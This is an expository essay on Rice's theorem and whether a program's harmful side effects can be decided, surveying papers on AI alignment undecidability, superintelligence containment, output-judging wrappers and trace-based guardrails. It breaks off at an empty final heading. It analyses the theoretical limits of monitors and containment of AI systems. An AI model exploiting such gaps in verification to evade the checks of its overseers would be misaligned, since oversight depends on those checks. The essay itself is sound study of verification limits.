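# Harm Through a Program's Side Effects and the Reach of Rice's Theorem

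## Programs, the functions they compute, and what Rice's theorem covers

Rice's theorem is a result in computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what computers can work out given unlimited time and memory. Henry Gordon Rice proved it in his doctoral thesis at Syracuse University and published it in 1953. Roughly, it states that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether the function the program computes has a given property, unless all computable functions have that property or none do. For example, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it computes squares, whether it ever returns zero, or whether it stops on every input, although each question is easy to answer for some programs.

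Rice's theorem often comes up when people ask whether anyone could build a perfect checker for harmful software. The theorem concerns the function a program computes, which in the mathematical sense used here is a table of inputs and answers. A program can also wipe a disk, tie up a processor for a week, or reveal a password through the time it takes to respond, and none of this needs to appear in the table. Whether undecidability still applies to such harms is therefore a separate question, and answering it requires knowing exactly what Rice proved.

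### Programs as numbers

The standard mathematical model of a program is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a finite set of internal states, a tape divided into cells with one symbol in each, and a head that sits over one cell at a time. At every step the machine reads the symbol under the head. A fixed, finite table then determines what symbol to write, which way to move the head and which state comes next, based on that symbol and the current state. The machine stops when it enters a halting state, and whatever is on the tape at that point is its output. Turing machines are impractical for writing real software, but they can compute anything that a program in C or Python can, so results about what Turing machines can compute also apply to programs in those languages.

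Because the table is finite, one can encode it as a natural number. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Dantsin and Wolpert, 2024) fixes an encoding in which every natural number describes some machine, and writes φₑ for the function that machine number *e* computes. Programs and numbers are then interchangeable, so one program can take another as its input.

The program's input-output function, φₑ, is a *partial* function, meaning that it may have no value for some inputs. If the machine runs forever on input 7, then φₑ is undefined at 7. Two partial functions are equal when they have values at the same inputs and those values agree. Failure to halt therefore affects which function a program computes. For example, a program that returns 4 on input 2 computes a different function from one that runs forever on input 2.

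Different programs can compute the same function. *Programs as Diagrams* (Pavlovic, 2022) gives four programs that double a number *m*. One adds *m* to itself, and another multiplies it by two. A third searches upwards from zero for the smallest *n* whose half is *m*, and a fourth searches for the smallest *n* such that (*n* + 1)/2 exceeds *m*. All four return 2*m*, but on an input of one million, each search program tries about two million candidates, while each of the others takes a single arithmetic operation. A programmer can always create another variant by inserting a pointless loop before the answer, so every computable partial function has infinitely many programs. Computability theorists call this result the padding lemma.

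### The halting problem and reductions

A yes-or-no question about programs defines a set of numbers, those of the programs for which the answer is yes. The question is *decidable* if a single algorithm stops with the right answer for every program, and undecidable otherwise.

The best-known undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input. If some algorithm H always did this correctly, one could write a program D that takes a program's number *e*, runs H to determine whether program *e* halts on input *e*, and does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs "halts" and stopping if H outputs "does not halt". D also has a number, *d*. D would then halt on input *d* exactly if it does not halt on input *d*, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

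Still, if a program halts, running it for long enough will show that it does. This makes the halting question *semi-decidable*, meaning that some method confirms every yes in finite time but may run forever without giving an answer when the true answer is no.

Mathematicians usually prove that another question is undecidable by using a *reduction* rather than repeating the argument about D. A reduction is a computable translation that turns each instance of the halting problem into an instance of the new question with the same answer. An algorithm for the new question would therefore also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

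### The theorem and its proof

Let P be a property of programs, treated here as a set of program numbers. P is *non-trivial* if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. P is *extensional* if, whenever two programs compute the same function, either both have it or neither does. In symbols, if φₘ = φₙ, then *m* is in P exactly when *n* is in P. Rice's theorem is that every non-trivial extensional property is undecidable.

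The proof is a reduction from the halting problem. Suppose some algorithm decides P. Let *loop* be a program that never halts on any input, and assume that *loop* lacks P. (If *loop* has P, use the opposite property instead, which is non-trivial, extensional and decidable whenever P is.) Since P is non-trivial, some program *b* has it. Now take any program *a* and any input *i*, and write a new program *t* that does the following on input *j*:

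1. Run *a* on *i* and throw the result away.
2. Run *b* on *j* and return whatever *b* returns.

If *a* halts on *i*, then *t* always reaches step 2 and computes the same function as *b*, so *t* has P. If *a* does not halt on *i*, then *t* never leaves step 1 on any input, so it computes the same function as *loop* and lacks P. Running the supposed algorithm for P on the text of *t* would therefore determine whether *a* halts on *i*. No algorithm can do that for every *a* and *i*, so P is undecidable. The argument requires only writing *t*, which is quick, and never running it.

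Where the proof uses extensionality matters a great deal for harm. When *a* halts, *t* computes the same function as *b*, but it is a different program because it does everything *a* does before starting *b*'s job. If *a* takes a year, *t* takes at least a year, and if *a* erases a file, *t* erases it too. The proof can carry P over from *b* to *t* only because it assumes that P depends solely on the function a program computes.

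Brossard (2026), in *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem*, gives a quite different proof that also depends on the property being unable to distinguish programs that compute the same function. It starts from Hilbert's tenth problem, the question of whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in whole numbers, which no algorithm can answer in general. Brossard takes one program with the property and one without it, and builds a new program from each. Both new programs search for a solution to the equation. If the search succeeds, each then behaves like the program it came from, so a decider for the property would give them different answers. If no solution exists, both search forever and therefore compute the same function, so the decider must give them the same answer. Comparing the two answers would therefore solve the equation problem.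 Unlike the textbook proof, this one doesn't require determining whether the never-halting program has the property. Brossard checked the proof in Rocq, a program that verifies formal proofs.

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, works with the set of values that a program produces over all its inputs, rather than the function it computes. An early lemma states the extensionality condition in that form: if two programs enumerate the same set, either both belong to the class in question or neither does. Rice also showed that the result holds even for programs that halt on every input. This extension does not carry over to functions, because some questions about a function become decidable when its program is guaranteed to halt. For example, running such a program on input 0 shows whether it returns 0 there.

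Rice's theorem rules out a single algorithm that is right about all programs, but it still allows proofs about particular ones. Rice remarked that there will be special methods for particular functions, and people routinely prove individual programs correct. For a single fixed program, the question is trivially decidable, because one of two algorithms, "print yes" and "print no", is right. Dantsin and Wolpert extend the theorem to recurrent neural networks, modelled as machines with exact arithmetic and unlimited memory, and likewise note that their result leaves room for algorithms that test restricted classes of networks.

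### Text, run and function

Textbooks usually explain the scope of Rice's theorem by contrasting "semantic" and "syntactic" properties. *Limits of Uniform Certification in the Standard Turing Model* (2026), for instance, defines a semantic property as one that depends on what a program computes and not on how someone wrote it. This definition is correct, but it can lead readers to assume that every other property concerns how the program is written, and confusion about harm tends to start with that assumption.

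Running time is not a property of the function a program computes, since the four doubling programs compute the same function but differ in running time. It isn't a property of the text in any ordinary sense either, because one generally cannot determine it by reading the program. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) uses the two-way division, so it has to classify running time and memory management as "semantically incidental (and thus syntactic)". This is consistent with Fox's definitions, but it puts a program's running time in the same category as its number of lines.

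Properties of programs can be sorted into three groups. Some concern the **text**: how many states the machine has, or whether the source code contains a certain instruction. Others concern the **run**, meaning what happens step by step as the program executes, such as how long it takes, which memory it accesses and what it sends to a printer. The rest concern the **function**, meaning the answers the program gives and the inputs on which it gives none, and only these fall under Rice's theorem.

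Loose wording can also make the theorem seem to cover more than it does. Lynch (2010), in *Automata, Computability, and Complexity*, introduces it to students as a general theorem about properties of a program's behaviour, which in everyday English includes overwriting a disk. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) actually makes the mistake, listing "the machine leaves this part of the memory untouched" among the properties that Rice proved nobody can check. The theorem it then sets out is about functions from inputs to outputs, and a program can overwrite memory without changing that function unless the memory holds the output. A perfect checker for untouched memory may well be impossible, but proving that requires another argument.

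### The swap test

A property is *extensional* if replacing a program with another that computes the same input-output function never changes whether the property holds. Rice's theorem makes every extensional property undecidable unless it is trivial. If such a replacement can change whether the property holds, the property is *intensional* and the theorem does not apply to it.

Two programs each double a number *m*. The first just returns 2*m*, while the second overwrites part of an attached disk and then returns 2*m*. A bare Turing machine has no disk, so we model the write as an extra instruction whose effect the program can never read back. The two programs then return the same output for every input. The same argument applies if the second program stalls for an hour instead of overwriting the disk.

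The property "returns an even number on every input" is extensional because it is true of both programs and of any other program that computes the same function. "Overwrites the disk" is intensional because it is true of only one of the two, even though they compute the same function. "Answers within a minute" is also intensional if one program answers in time and the other stalls.

A third doubling program shows why properties of a program's text and properties of its run need separate groups. It contains the instruction to overwrite the disk, but that instruction runs only if a certain condition holds, and the condition never does. A search of the source code finds the instruction even though the disk is safe. Establishing that the disk is safe requires working out that the condition never holds, which can be made arbitrarily hard.

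One pair of programs that compute the same function but differ on a property is enough to show that the property is intensional, whereas showing that it is extensional requires an argument that covers every pair. Keller (2009), in *Rice's Theorem*, shows that "halts within 100 steps when started on a blank tape" is intensional by observing that machines which accept the same inputs can differ on it. Fox shows more generally that a property is intensional if it requires programs to finish within some computable limit that depends on the length of the input. Padding any program that has the property with useless steps until it overruns the limit removes the property without changing the function. Fox concludes that Rice's theorem cannot settle whether such a property is decidable.

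One also has to decide in advance what counts as the function. Many courses state the theorem for the language a machine accepts, which is the set of inputs for which it outputs yes. This version doesn't distinguish rejecting an input from running forever on it. A handout from Swarthmore College lists "halts and rejects the empty string" as a property of the accepted language, but it fails the swap test, because a machine that hangs on the empty string can accept the same language as a machine that rejects it. If the theorem is stated for partial functions instead, the two machines compute different functions, because only the machine that rejects has a value on the empty string, and the property is extensional.

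We can't apply the test to the statement "this program is harmful" until we define harm. If harm means only returning a dangerous answer, swapping the program for another that computes the same function can't change whether it is harmful, but the swap can change this if overwriting the disk also counts as harm.

### What "outside the theorem" means

A question about a program may be undecidable even when Rice's theorem does not apply to it, but not every interesting question about a program is undecidable. A footnote by Hemaspaandra and Rothe, in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*, gives the example of whether a machine runs for at least seven steps on input 1776. This is a property of the run, since padding can change it while the function stays the same. It is decidable because we can start the machine on 1776 and count up to seven steps.

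The same reasoning applies to any fixed number of steps, not just seven. Whether a program overwrites the disk within its first billion steps on a given input is also decidable, though the check takes longer.

Hemaspaandra and Rothe's footnote contrasts this with the question of whether a machine runs forever on at least one input. That question is undecidable, but they note that Rice's theorem does not directly apply to it. They use the version about accepted languages, which does not distinguish running forever from rejecting. For partial functions, the question is extensional and Rice's theorem covers it.

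The table below sorts a few properties by what they concern. In the two rows about the head, the input is given along with the machine.

| Property of a machine | Concerns | Can a swap change it? | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has exactly 15 states | Text | Yes | Yes |
| Runs at least seven steps on input 1776 | Run | Yes | Yes |
| Ever moves its head left | Run | Yes | Yes |
| Ever tries to move its head off the left end of the tape | Run | Yes | No |
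| Halts on every input | Function | No | No |
| Returns double every input | Function | No | No |

The two rows about the head come from Khan's lecture slides in *Computability Theory*. They are worth working through because their questions sound so similar.

We can find out whether a machine ever moves its head left by running it for as many steps as it has states, plus the length of the input, plus one. If the head has not moved left by then, it never will. A head that only moves right soon passes the end of the input and reads only blank cells, so from then on the machine's state alone determines its next step. Because the machine has finitely many states, one must soon recur, and after that the machine repeats the same rightward moves forever.

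No such limit exists for a machine that might run its head off the left end of the tape. Khan proves this with a reduction from a close relative of the halting problem, the question of whether a machine M accepts an input *w*. Khan builds a machine N that marks the left end of its tape and simulates M on *w*, staying to the right of the mark. If M accepts, N moves its head past the mark. N therefore overruns the tape exactly when M accepts *w*, so a method that could always predict the overrun would also decide whether M accepts *w*, which no algorithm can do.

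Both questions are about where the head goes during a run, and Rice's theorem covers neither. A short stretch of the run is always enough to determine whether the head ever moves left, but an overrun can come after any amount of computation. A program can also overwrite the disk after any amount of computation, and a similar reduction from the halting problem shows that whether it will *ever* do so, with no deadline, is undecidable. Some questions about how a program reaches its answers, such as how fast its running time grows with the input, are also undecidable, and the proofs don't use Rice's theorem either.

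## The view that harm is fixed by what a program outputs

Several writers on AI safety treat harm as depending only on the output a program gives for each input. If they are right, harm is extensional, and Rice's theorem directly implies that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it is safe.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) states the view most explicitly, in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. The paper defines an alignment property as a set P of partial computable functions, and a program is aligned if the function it computes belongs to P. Two programs that compute the same function are therefore either both aligned or both misaligned, so Rice's theorem applies whenever P contains some functions and omits others. Gumbau Mezquita later breaks P down into a condition for each input, and violating the condition at any one input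 makes the program unsafe. In a short note on scope, Gumbau Mezquita defends the definition by distinguishing input-output behaviour from structural features, such as having at most 100 states, and classes safety as behaviour because "safety is about what the system does, not about its source code".

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) define alignment using a program they call a judge. They first proposed it in a preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). The judge J takes an input *i* and the output *o* that an AI model M gave for it, and returns true if *o* is acceptable and false if it isn't. M is aligned if J returns true for every input. Melo and colleagues assume that someone has already written a perfect judge, so the only question left is whether a given model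 always satisfies it.

They adapt the usual proof for the halting problem to argue that no verifier can answer this question for every model. Given a verifier V, one can write a model that first runs V on the model's own code. The model then returns an output that J rejects if V returned "aligned", and only outputs that J accepts if V returned "misaligned".

Their formal proof uses Rice's theorem, on the grounds that two machines accepting the same language either both satisfy the judge or both fail it. This isn't quite right, since two machines can accept the same inputs and write different outputs. The argument works if one replaces "accept the same language" with "compute the same function".

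Brennan (2023) applies similar reasoning to regulation in *AI Ethical Compliance is Undecidable*. Brennan argues from the halting problem that no procedure can reliably determine in advance, for all AI systems and inputs, whether a system's output will consistently conform to an ethical norm.

### A system that can only answer

The view is most convincing for a system whose only contact with the world is its answer. Gumbau Mezquita describes a similar system under the heading of AI boxing, a closed "oracle" with no actuators and no external network. Suppose such an oracle receives a question, computes in perfect isolation and returns a single text, and nobody can observe anything else about it, including how long it takes.

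Two programs that compute the same function would return the same text to every question, so they would give readers the same information to act on. Swapping one for the other therefore can't change whether the oracle does harm. Doing harm is also a non-trivial property, so Rice's theorem applies. For example, one program might always return a blank page, while another might answer every question with working instructions for making a nerve agent.

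The proof of the theorem also works here without complication. Its program *t* starts by running an arbitrary program *a*, which affects nobody because it runs inside the oracle. If *t* is written to return the nerve agent instructions afterwards, it is harmful exactly if *a* halts.

Some real systems come fairly close to this, such as a chatbot that only produces text. Melo and colleagues also allow an output to be a command to an actuator, so a robot controller that computes one movement each time it runs could qualify too. Even for a program that affects the world in other ways, no algorithm can determine in general whether it will ever return a harmful answer. The view is wrong only if harm includes something besides harmful answers.

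### What a system does besides answering

Gumbau Mezquita is right that safety isn't about source code, but it doesn't follow that safety is extensional, meaning that it depends only on the input-output function. That inference leaves out everything else a system does during the run. The doubling program that overwrites a disk, for example, computes the same function as one that only doubles. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem about sets of functions is still correct, but the assumption that safety is such a set is doubtful.

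Fox raises this objection in print, although Fox also starts from the premise that an intelligent machine acts on the world based only on its program's output. Fox defines a *contained* machine as one that leaks no classified information, either in its outputs or in the way it computes them. For any contained machine, one can build another that writes a secret on its tape, erases it, and then runs exactly as the original does. Both machines compute the same function, but anyone watching the second machine's tape can read the secret.

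Fox's definition of a *moral* machine also depends on how the machine computes. It excludes a machine that needs a devastating amount of energy, or a data centre the size of the Earth. Fox argues that it should also exclude one that habitually deliberates for too long. In Fox's example, a driverless bus carrying twenty schoolchildren is heading towards a cliff and has less than a second to choose a course. Fox concludes that Rice's theorem can't establish that containment or morality is undecidable, which leaves open whether they are decidable.

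These examples don't fit Fox's starting premise very well, since a visible tape and a ticking clock both connect the machine to the world through something other than its output. I think we should give up the premise rather than the examples, because real computers take time to run and use electricity.

Other papers switch from "behaviour" to "input-output function" without comment. Melo and colleagues list "Does this neural network-based AI ever reach a certain internal state?" among the questions that Rice's theorem covers, but two programs can give identical answers even if only one of them reaches that state. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) also applies the theorem to the property "This agent only accesses approved APIs", where an API is an interface through which one program uses another. An agent could call a forbidden API, ignore the reply, and return the same answer as an agent that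 never made the call.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that no procedure can certify that a system is an artificial general intelligence. Majumdar calls a property semantic if it depends only on input-output behaviour, and claims that being an AGI is semantic. But the paper's definition of AGI includes budgets for compute, memory and time. Adding useless work to a qualifying agent would eventually push it over budget without changing any of its answers. Considering only agents that stay within budget would avoid this problem, but Rice's theorem is about all programs and doesn't automatically hold for a restricted class.

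### Replacing rejected outputs

Since no verifier works for arbitrary models, Melo and colleagues propose building alignment into the system. For any model M that always halts, they add a wrapper that works as follows:

1. Run M on the input *i* and hold back its output *o*.
2. Run the judge on *i* and *o*.
3. Release *o* if the judge returns true. Otherwise, release a dummy output that the judge accepts.

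The judge accepts every output that leaves the wrapper, and nobody has to analyse M to know this. Melo and colleagues compare this to clipping an image classifier's confidence score so that it lies between 0 and 1. They note that the wrapper adds running time and that the dummy outputs may make the system less accurate.

M has already finished running by step 2. If M overwrites a disk and then returns a dangerous text, the wrapper replaces the text, but the disk stays overwritten. If M overwrites the disk and then returns a correct 2*m*, the wrapper doesn't replace the output, because the judge receives the same input and output as it would from a harmless doubling program. A better judge wouldn't help, because any function of *i* and *o* alone must give the same result for both programs.

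Melo and colleagues also point out that if every input has exactly L bits, one could in principle check a halting model by judging its output on all 2ᴸ possible inputs. This check also misses harm done through side effects, and it could be dangerous to carry out, because running the disk-overwriting program on every input would overwrite the disk during the check.

The wrapper does work if M can affect the world only through the output that the wrapper holds back. For example, a robot's motors might receive a command only after the judge has accepted it. But this is the oracle case again, and the hardware and operating system around M have to provide the isolation, because the judge can't.

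Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is limited even for outputs, because their judge assesses one output of a language model at a time. An agent that calls the model in a loop may never halt, and nothing guarantees that its behavior as a whole would satisfy the judge.

### Halting and stopping in time

Melo and colleagues also want AI systems to reach a final state after finitely many steps. The wrapper depends on this, because if M runs forever there is no output to judge. They describe halting as a constraint that the judge should impose. But a judge that takes an output as its argument can't run until M has produced one, so some other part of the system has to make sure that M halts.

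"Halts on every input" is an extensional property, so it is undecidable by Rice's theorem. One can still build systems that always halt, and Melo and colleagues suggest adding a counter that stops the system after a fixed number of steps.

"Halts within N steps on every input" is an intensional property, since padding a program with extra steps can break it without changing the program's output. The property is decidable for any fixed N. A Turing machine can read at most N cells in N steps, so running it for N steps on every input of up to N symbols is enough to check.

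The distinction matters for harm because we can know that a program will halt without knowing when. Melo and colleagues say the limit should be tractable and give 2⁸⁰ steps as an example. At a billion steps per second, a single processor would take about 38 million years to run that many. A program that stopped just before this limit would satisfy the halting requirement but would stop far too late to help the children on the bus.

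The 2025 version of the proposal does take running time into account. It adds a formula for a penalty that the preprint described only in words:

U(*t*, *s*) = R(*s*) − C(*t*)

R(*s*) is the reward for reaching state *s*, and C(*t*) is a penalty that rises with operating time *t* until it exceeds every possible reward. Two programs that reach the same state at different times get different scores, so U, unlike the judge, depends on operating time. But the penalty can stop a program only if the system pursues U, and whether a system pursues the objective its designers gave it is the problem Melo and colleagues set out to solve.

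They also overstate what halting achieves for outputs, writing that ensuring that halting is decidable makes other non-trivial properties decidable too, including alignment. This is true if there are finitely many possible inputs, as with the L-bit models, but it fails if inputs can be any length. For any program *a* and input *i*, we can write a new program that, on input *n*, runs *a* on *i* for *n* steps, then returns a harmful answer if *a* has halted and a harmless one if it hasn't. The new program always halts, and it is safe exactly if *a* never halts on *i*. An algorithm that could check the outputs of every always-halting program would therefore solve the halting problem.

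Gumbau Mezquita criticises the same claim using Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no algorithm can list all the logical sentences that are true in every finite structure. Exhaustive search can certify one fixed finite system, but no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property holds across all finite hardware configurations. The proof uses a vocabulary that describes the machine's state, head position and tape at each moment, so it can express facts about the run that Gumbau Mezquita's definition of an alignment property leaves out.

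### Counting side effects as output

One could reply that the disk example defines output too narrowly, and that if overwriting a disk matters, the function should include it. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) models a program this way, as a function from inputs to pairs of an ordinary output and an "effect-trace", which records actions such as API calls and database writes. Two programs that always produce the same pairs either both comply with a policy on effects or both violate it, so compliance is extensional for this larger function.

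On input *m*, the harmless doubling program now gives (2*m*, no effects), and the other gives (2*m*, disk overwritten). The two programs therefore compute different functions and no longer show that harm is intensional. However, McCann quotes a version of Rice's theorem about ordinary computable functions. Extending it to programs with effects takes a further argument, and some theorems do count actions as output in this way.

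How much harm this covers depends on what goes into the trace. If it contains only actions such as API calls and database writes, a program that wastes a ruinous amount of electricity can still produce the same pairs as a harmless one. Programs that never finish are also a problem. A program that overwrites the disk and then loops forever returns no output, so McCann's function, read literally, has no value for that input and doesn't include the overwritten disk.

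## The view that harm is an act performed while the program runs

On a second view, a program is harmful if it performs certain acts while it runs, regardless of what it returns or whether it returns anything. Writers who take this view also conclude that no algorithm can recognise every harmful program. Rice's theorem as Rice stated it doesn't cover acts, so they have to build the reduction from the halting problem themselves.

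### Running a machine, then doing harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) made the argument that several later papers build on in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*. They asked whether people could contain a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, and split the task into two functions. Harm(R, D) would determine whether running program R on input D will harm humans, where D can be as complicated as the state of the world. Control(R, D) would allow the run only if Harm returned false.

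Their proof assumes that R's programming language contains an instruction, HarmHumans(), that harms humans and finishes in finite time. It could open a valve at a chemical plant, for example. Given any Turing machine T and input I, they write a program called HaltHarm that does the following:

1. Run T on I.
2. Execute HarmHumans().

The program reaches step 2 and hurts people only if T halts on I; otherwise it stays in step 1 forever and hurts nobody. If a Harm function were right about every program, we could apply it to HaltHarm to determine whether T halts on I. No algorithm can do that for every T and I, so no algorithm can compute Harm. A perfect Control function is impossible for the same reason, because it would block HaltHarm exactly when T halts on I. This result applies to judging programs before they run and does not cover refusing the instruction when the program calls it.

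HaltHarm looks almost identical to the program *t* in the proof of Rice's theorem, which also runs one program and then another. But *t* has the property in question because it computes the same function as *b*, whereas HaltHarm is harmful because it executes an instruction. Suppose HaltHarm returns 0 after step 2, and a second program runs T on I and returns 0 without calling HarmHumans(). Both programs return 0 if T halts and return nothing if it doesn't, so they compute the same function. But when T halts, only HaltHarm hurts anybody. Harm therefore fails the swap test, and Rice's theorem doesn't cover it. The reduction still works because it never assumes that harm depends on the function.

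Alfonseca and colleagues cite Rice's theorem in a later passage about whether we could recognise a superintelligence if we built one. They say it makes any non-trivial property of a Turing machine undecidable, and give "harm humans" as an example. This is false unless the property must also be extensional, since having exactly 15 states is non-trivial but decidable. Their main theorem doesn't depend on this passage.

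The paper's glossary also makes its view of harm a little less clear. It defines a superintelligent machine as one that acts on the world as a function of its program's output, which fits the first view of harm. On that view, HarmHumans() would have to be a dangerous command that the program returns. The reduction works either way, but the paper formally assumes that the language contains an "explicit operation" that harms humans, and an operation takes effect when the program executes it.

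### The isolation premise

HaltHarm tracks halting only if step 1 is harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues justify this assumption in half a sentence, on the grounds that "a Turing machine is isolated from the external world". The journal version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), keeps the sentence word for word but changes the framing. It describes a hypothetical in which experts test a superintelligence in perfect confinement before deciding whether to release it, and its claim is about "total" containment.

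The proof chooses T from the plain Turing machines, which have no HarmHumans() instruction, and R from the larger language, which includes it. If T could contain the instruction, T might call it and then loop forever. HaltHarm would then hurt people even though T never halts, so the answer from Harm would no longer show whether T halts. Restricting T to plain machines is legitimate because the halting problem is already undecidable for them.

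The premise is true by definition as a mathematical statement, but it is less obvious as a claim about a physical computer running T, because a processor takes time and draws power during any simulation.

Both versions also argue that any procedure for computing Harm must simulate R in isolation, because checking for harm must not cause harm. This argument is unnecessary because the theorem rules out every algorithm, including those that only read R's code.

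Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, state what the reduction requires. They start with a specification of something that must never happen, such as a program escaping from its sandbox (a restricted environment for running untrusted code). One can check whether a program violates the specification on a given input within a given number of steps. A program is unsafe if it does so on some input after finitely many steps. Kang and Kim assume that at least one unsafe program Q exists, and that simulating a Turing machine before starting Q neither causes a violation itself nor prevents Q's violation if the simulation halts. The reduction then shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it is unsafe.

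The reduction works only if the simulation does not prevent the harm. For example, a long simulation would delay the harm past the thousandth step if the property were "overwrites the disk within its first thousand steps on input 0", so the reduction fails, as it should for a decidable property.

Kang and Kim remark that textbooks use the same reduction to prove Rice's theorem. They don't invoke the theorem itself, because it concerns the function a program computes, while "escape is a property of the run".

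Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, need a similar premise for a different proof. They call a program harmful if it enters certain predefined states during execution, and they consider a checker that never makes a false claim but may decline to answer. They show that for any such checker, there is a program that the checker can't judge but that people who trust the checker can judge correctly, with a proof. These programs refer to the checker's verdicts and may therefore have to run the checker, so Panigrahy and Sharan assume that the checker doesn't enter a harmful state itself. They present the result as one case of a general theorem with the same conditions as Rice's. This overstates the reach of Rice's theorem, which doesn't cover the states a program passes through.

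### Rice's theorem for traces

HaltHarm deals with one forbidden act. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves a theorem that covers every rule about which actions a program performs.

Their model is the *action machine*, a Turing machine with an extra tape that it can write on but never read. The head on this tape moves only to the right, so the machine can't erase what it has written. Writing a symbol on the tape counts as performing an action, which might be a command to a device, a call to the operating system or a character written to a file. The *trace* of a program on an input is the sequence of actions it performs. It can be empty, finite or infinite, and a program has a trace on every input whether or not it halts.

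The *behavior* of a program *p*, written βₚ, is the function that gives its trace for each input. Amer and colleagues call a policy *behavioral* if it forbids both *p* and *q* or permits both whenever βₚ = β_q. This is the definition of extensionality with traces in place of outputs. A ban on overwriting the disk is behavioral, because two programs with the same trace on every input both overwrite it or both don't. A returned answer is part of a program's behavior only if the program writes it out as a series of actions, which is easy to arrange.

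The theorem is that every behavioral policy is undecidable if it forbids at least one program and permits at least one. For the proof, assume first that the policy permits programs that never perform any action. Pick a program *q* that it forbids. For any machine M, write a new program that does the following on input *x*:

1. Simulate M on M's own number, performing no action.
2. If the simulation halts, perform the actions that *q* performs on *x*.

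If M halts on its own number, the new program has the same trace as *q* on every input, so the policy forbids it. If M doesn't halt, the new program never performs an action, so the policy permits it. An algorithm that decides which programs the policy permits could therefore determine which machines halt on their own numbers, and no algorithm can do that.

Some policies forbid programs that do nothing. For example, a rule may require a pacemaker controller to send at least one pulse. For these policies, the same construction works with a permitted *q*, and the two verdicts swap.

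Amer and colleagues point out that the old proof carries over to traces because "the program performs no action while it waits". This is the isolation premise again, this time built into the model. The simulation runs on the machine's work tapes, and nothing written on a work tape counts as an action.

The theorem implies that, for any non-empty set of harmful actions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will perform one of them on a given input, or whether any input will make it do so. A rule with a deadline isn't behavioral, because two programs can perform the same actions at different times.

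Amer and colleagues also use traces to treat a case that seemed to belong to the first view, in which a program only produces text and the harm comes from whoever reads it. They define an *instructable* recipient as one who carries out any program encoded in a message, exactly and with unlimited time and memory. A message can tell this recipient to simulate M and then do something harmful, so no algorithm can determine for every message whether it will lead to harm. Real readers are not instructable in this sense, since they get bored and make mistakes, and Amer and colleagues say they haven't proved a theorem about persuasion.

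### Confirming harm and confirming safety

Some undecidable questions are still semi-decidable, and for harm it matters a lot which answer one can confirm. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, examines this for a gatekeeper who must approve or reject programs and back each verdict with finite evidence that a machine can check.

In Pérez-Acle's model a program can do three visible things. It can perform a forbidden operation, publish a value, or return an answer, which ends the run. Its *observable behaviour* on an input is the finite or infinite sequence of forbidden operations and published values, in order, followed by the returned answer if there is one. Pérez-Acle considers rules that depend only on this behaviour, and studies three in detail:

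- **Safety:** the program never performs the forbidden operation on input 0.
- **Confidentiality:** the program publishes the same sequence whichever of two values a secret has.
- **Response:** the program eventually returns an answer on every input.

The gatekeeper can confirm any violation of the safety rule if it is given the number of steps after which the forbidden operation occurs, because it can run the program for that long and check. But no method can confirm every safe program without sometimes approving an unsafe one. A version of HaltHarm is safe exactly when the machine it simulates never halts, so a method that did so would also confirm every case of not halting. Running that method alongside the simulation and waiting to see which finished first would then solve the halting problem.

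Pérez-Acle gives an example that doesn't mention Turing machines. A program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote.

Confidentiality is worse, because evidence can't always confirm a leak either. Suppose a program publishes 0 straight away if the secret is 0. If the secret is 1, it first simulates a machine and publishes 0 only if the machine halts. If the machine never halts, one run publishes a 0 and the other publishes nothing, so the rule counts this as a leak. But someone watching the second run can't tell whether the 0 is late or never coming. Response fails in both directions too. No finite record can show that a program answers infinitely many inputs, and a program that never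 answers looks like one that is slow. (With a time limit all three rules become decidable, though Pérez-Acle proves that the checking can take nearly as long as the limit.)

One theorem explains these results. A *pattern* is a finite record of visible events on finitely many inputs. A program extends a pattern if it does everything in the record, in the same order, and possibly more afterwards. Pérez-Acle proves that evidence can confirm membership of a category of programs exactly when some algorithm can list a set of patterns such that a program is in the category if and only if it extends at least one of them. The unsafe programs form such a category, since the patterns are the finite records that contain the forbidden operation on input 0. The safe programs don't form one, because a program with a clean record can perform the operation at its next step. The programs that answer every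 input don't either, because no pattern covers infinitely many inputs.

Every program extends the empty pattern, including one that never does anything visible. Evidence can therefore never fully confirm that a program belongs to the same category as this silent program, unless every program does. Under a ban on a harmful act, that category is the safe one.

Pérez-Acle therefore advises that if people want a requirement that evidence can confirm, they should require the program to do something visible, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts, rather than forbid it from ever doing something.

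If a checkable set of rules for approving programs never approves an unsafe one, it also fails to approve some safe one. To show this, Pérez-Acle writes a program that searches for evidence on which the rules would approve that very program, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds any. If the rules did approve it, it would be unsafe, contrary to assumption. The rules therefore never approve it, so the search goes on forever and the program is safe. The program is only slightly longer than the rules, so this failure doesn't depend on enormous programs that nobody would write.

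Kang and Kim prove a related limit on testing. Suppose a tester tries one input after another, looking for a violation, and gives up after some computable number of attempts. Any violation it reports is real, but it will report "none found" for infinitely many unsafe programs, even if the inputs come from an AI trained on every known exploit. If it missed only finitely many, someone could list them in a table and combine the table with the tester to classify every program correctly, which is impossible. A better way of choosing inputs finds more violations within the same number of attempts but can't make "none found" reliable for all programs.

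### What happens with random programs

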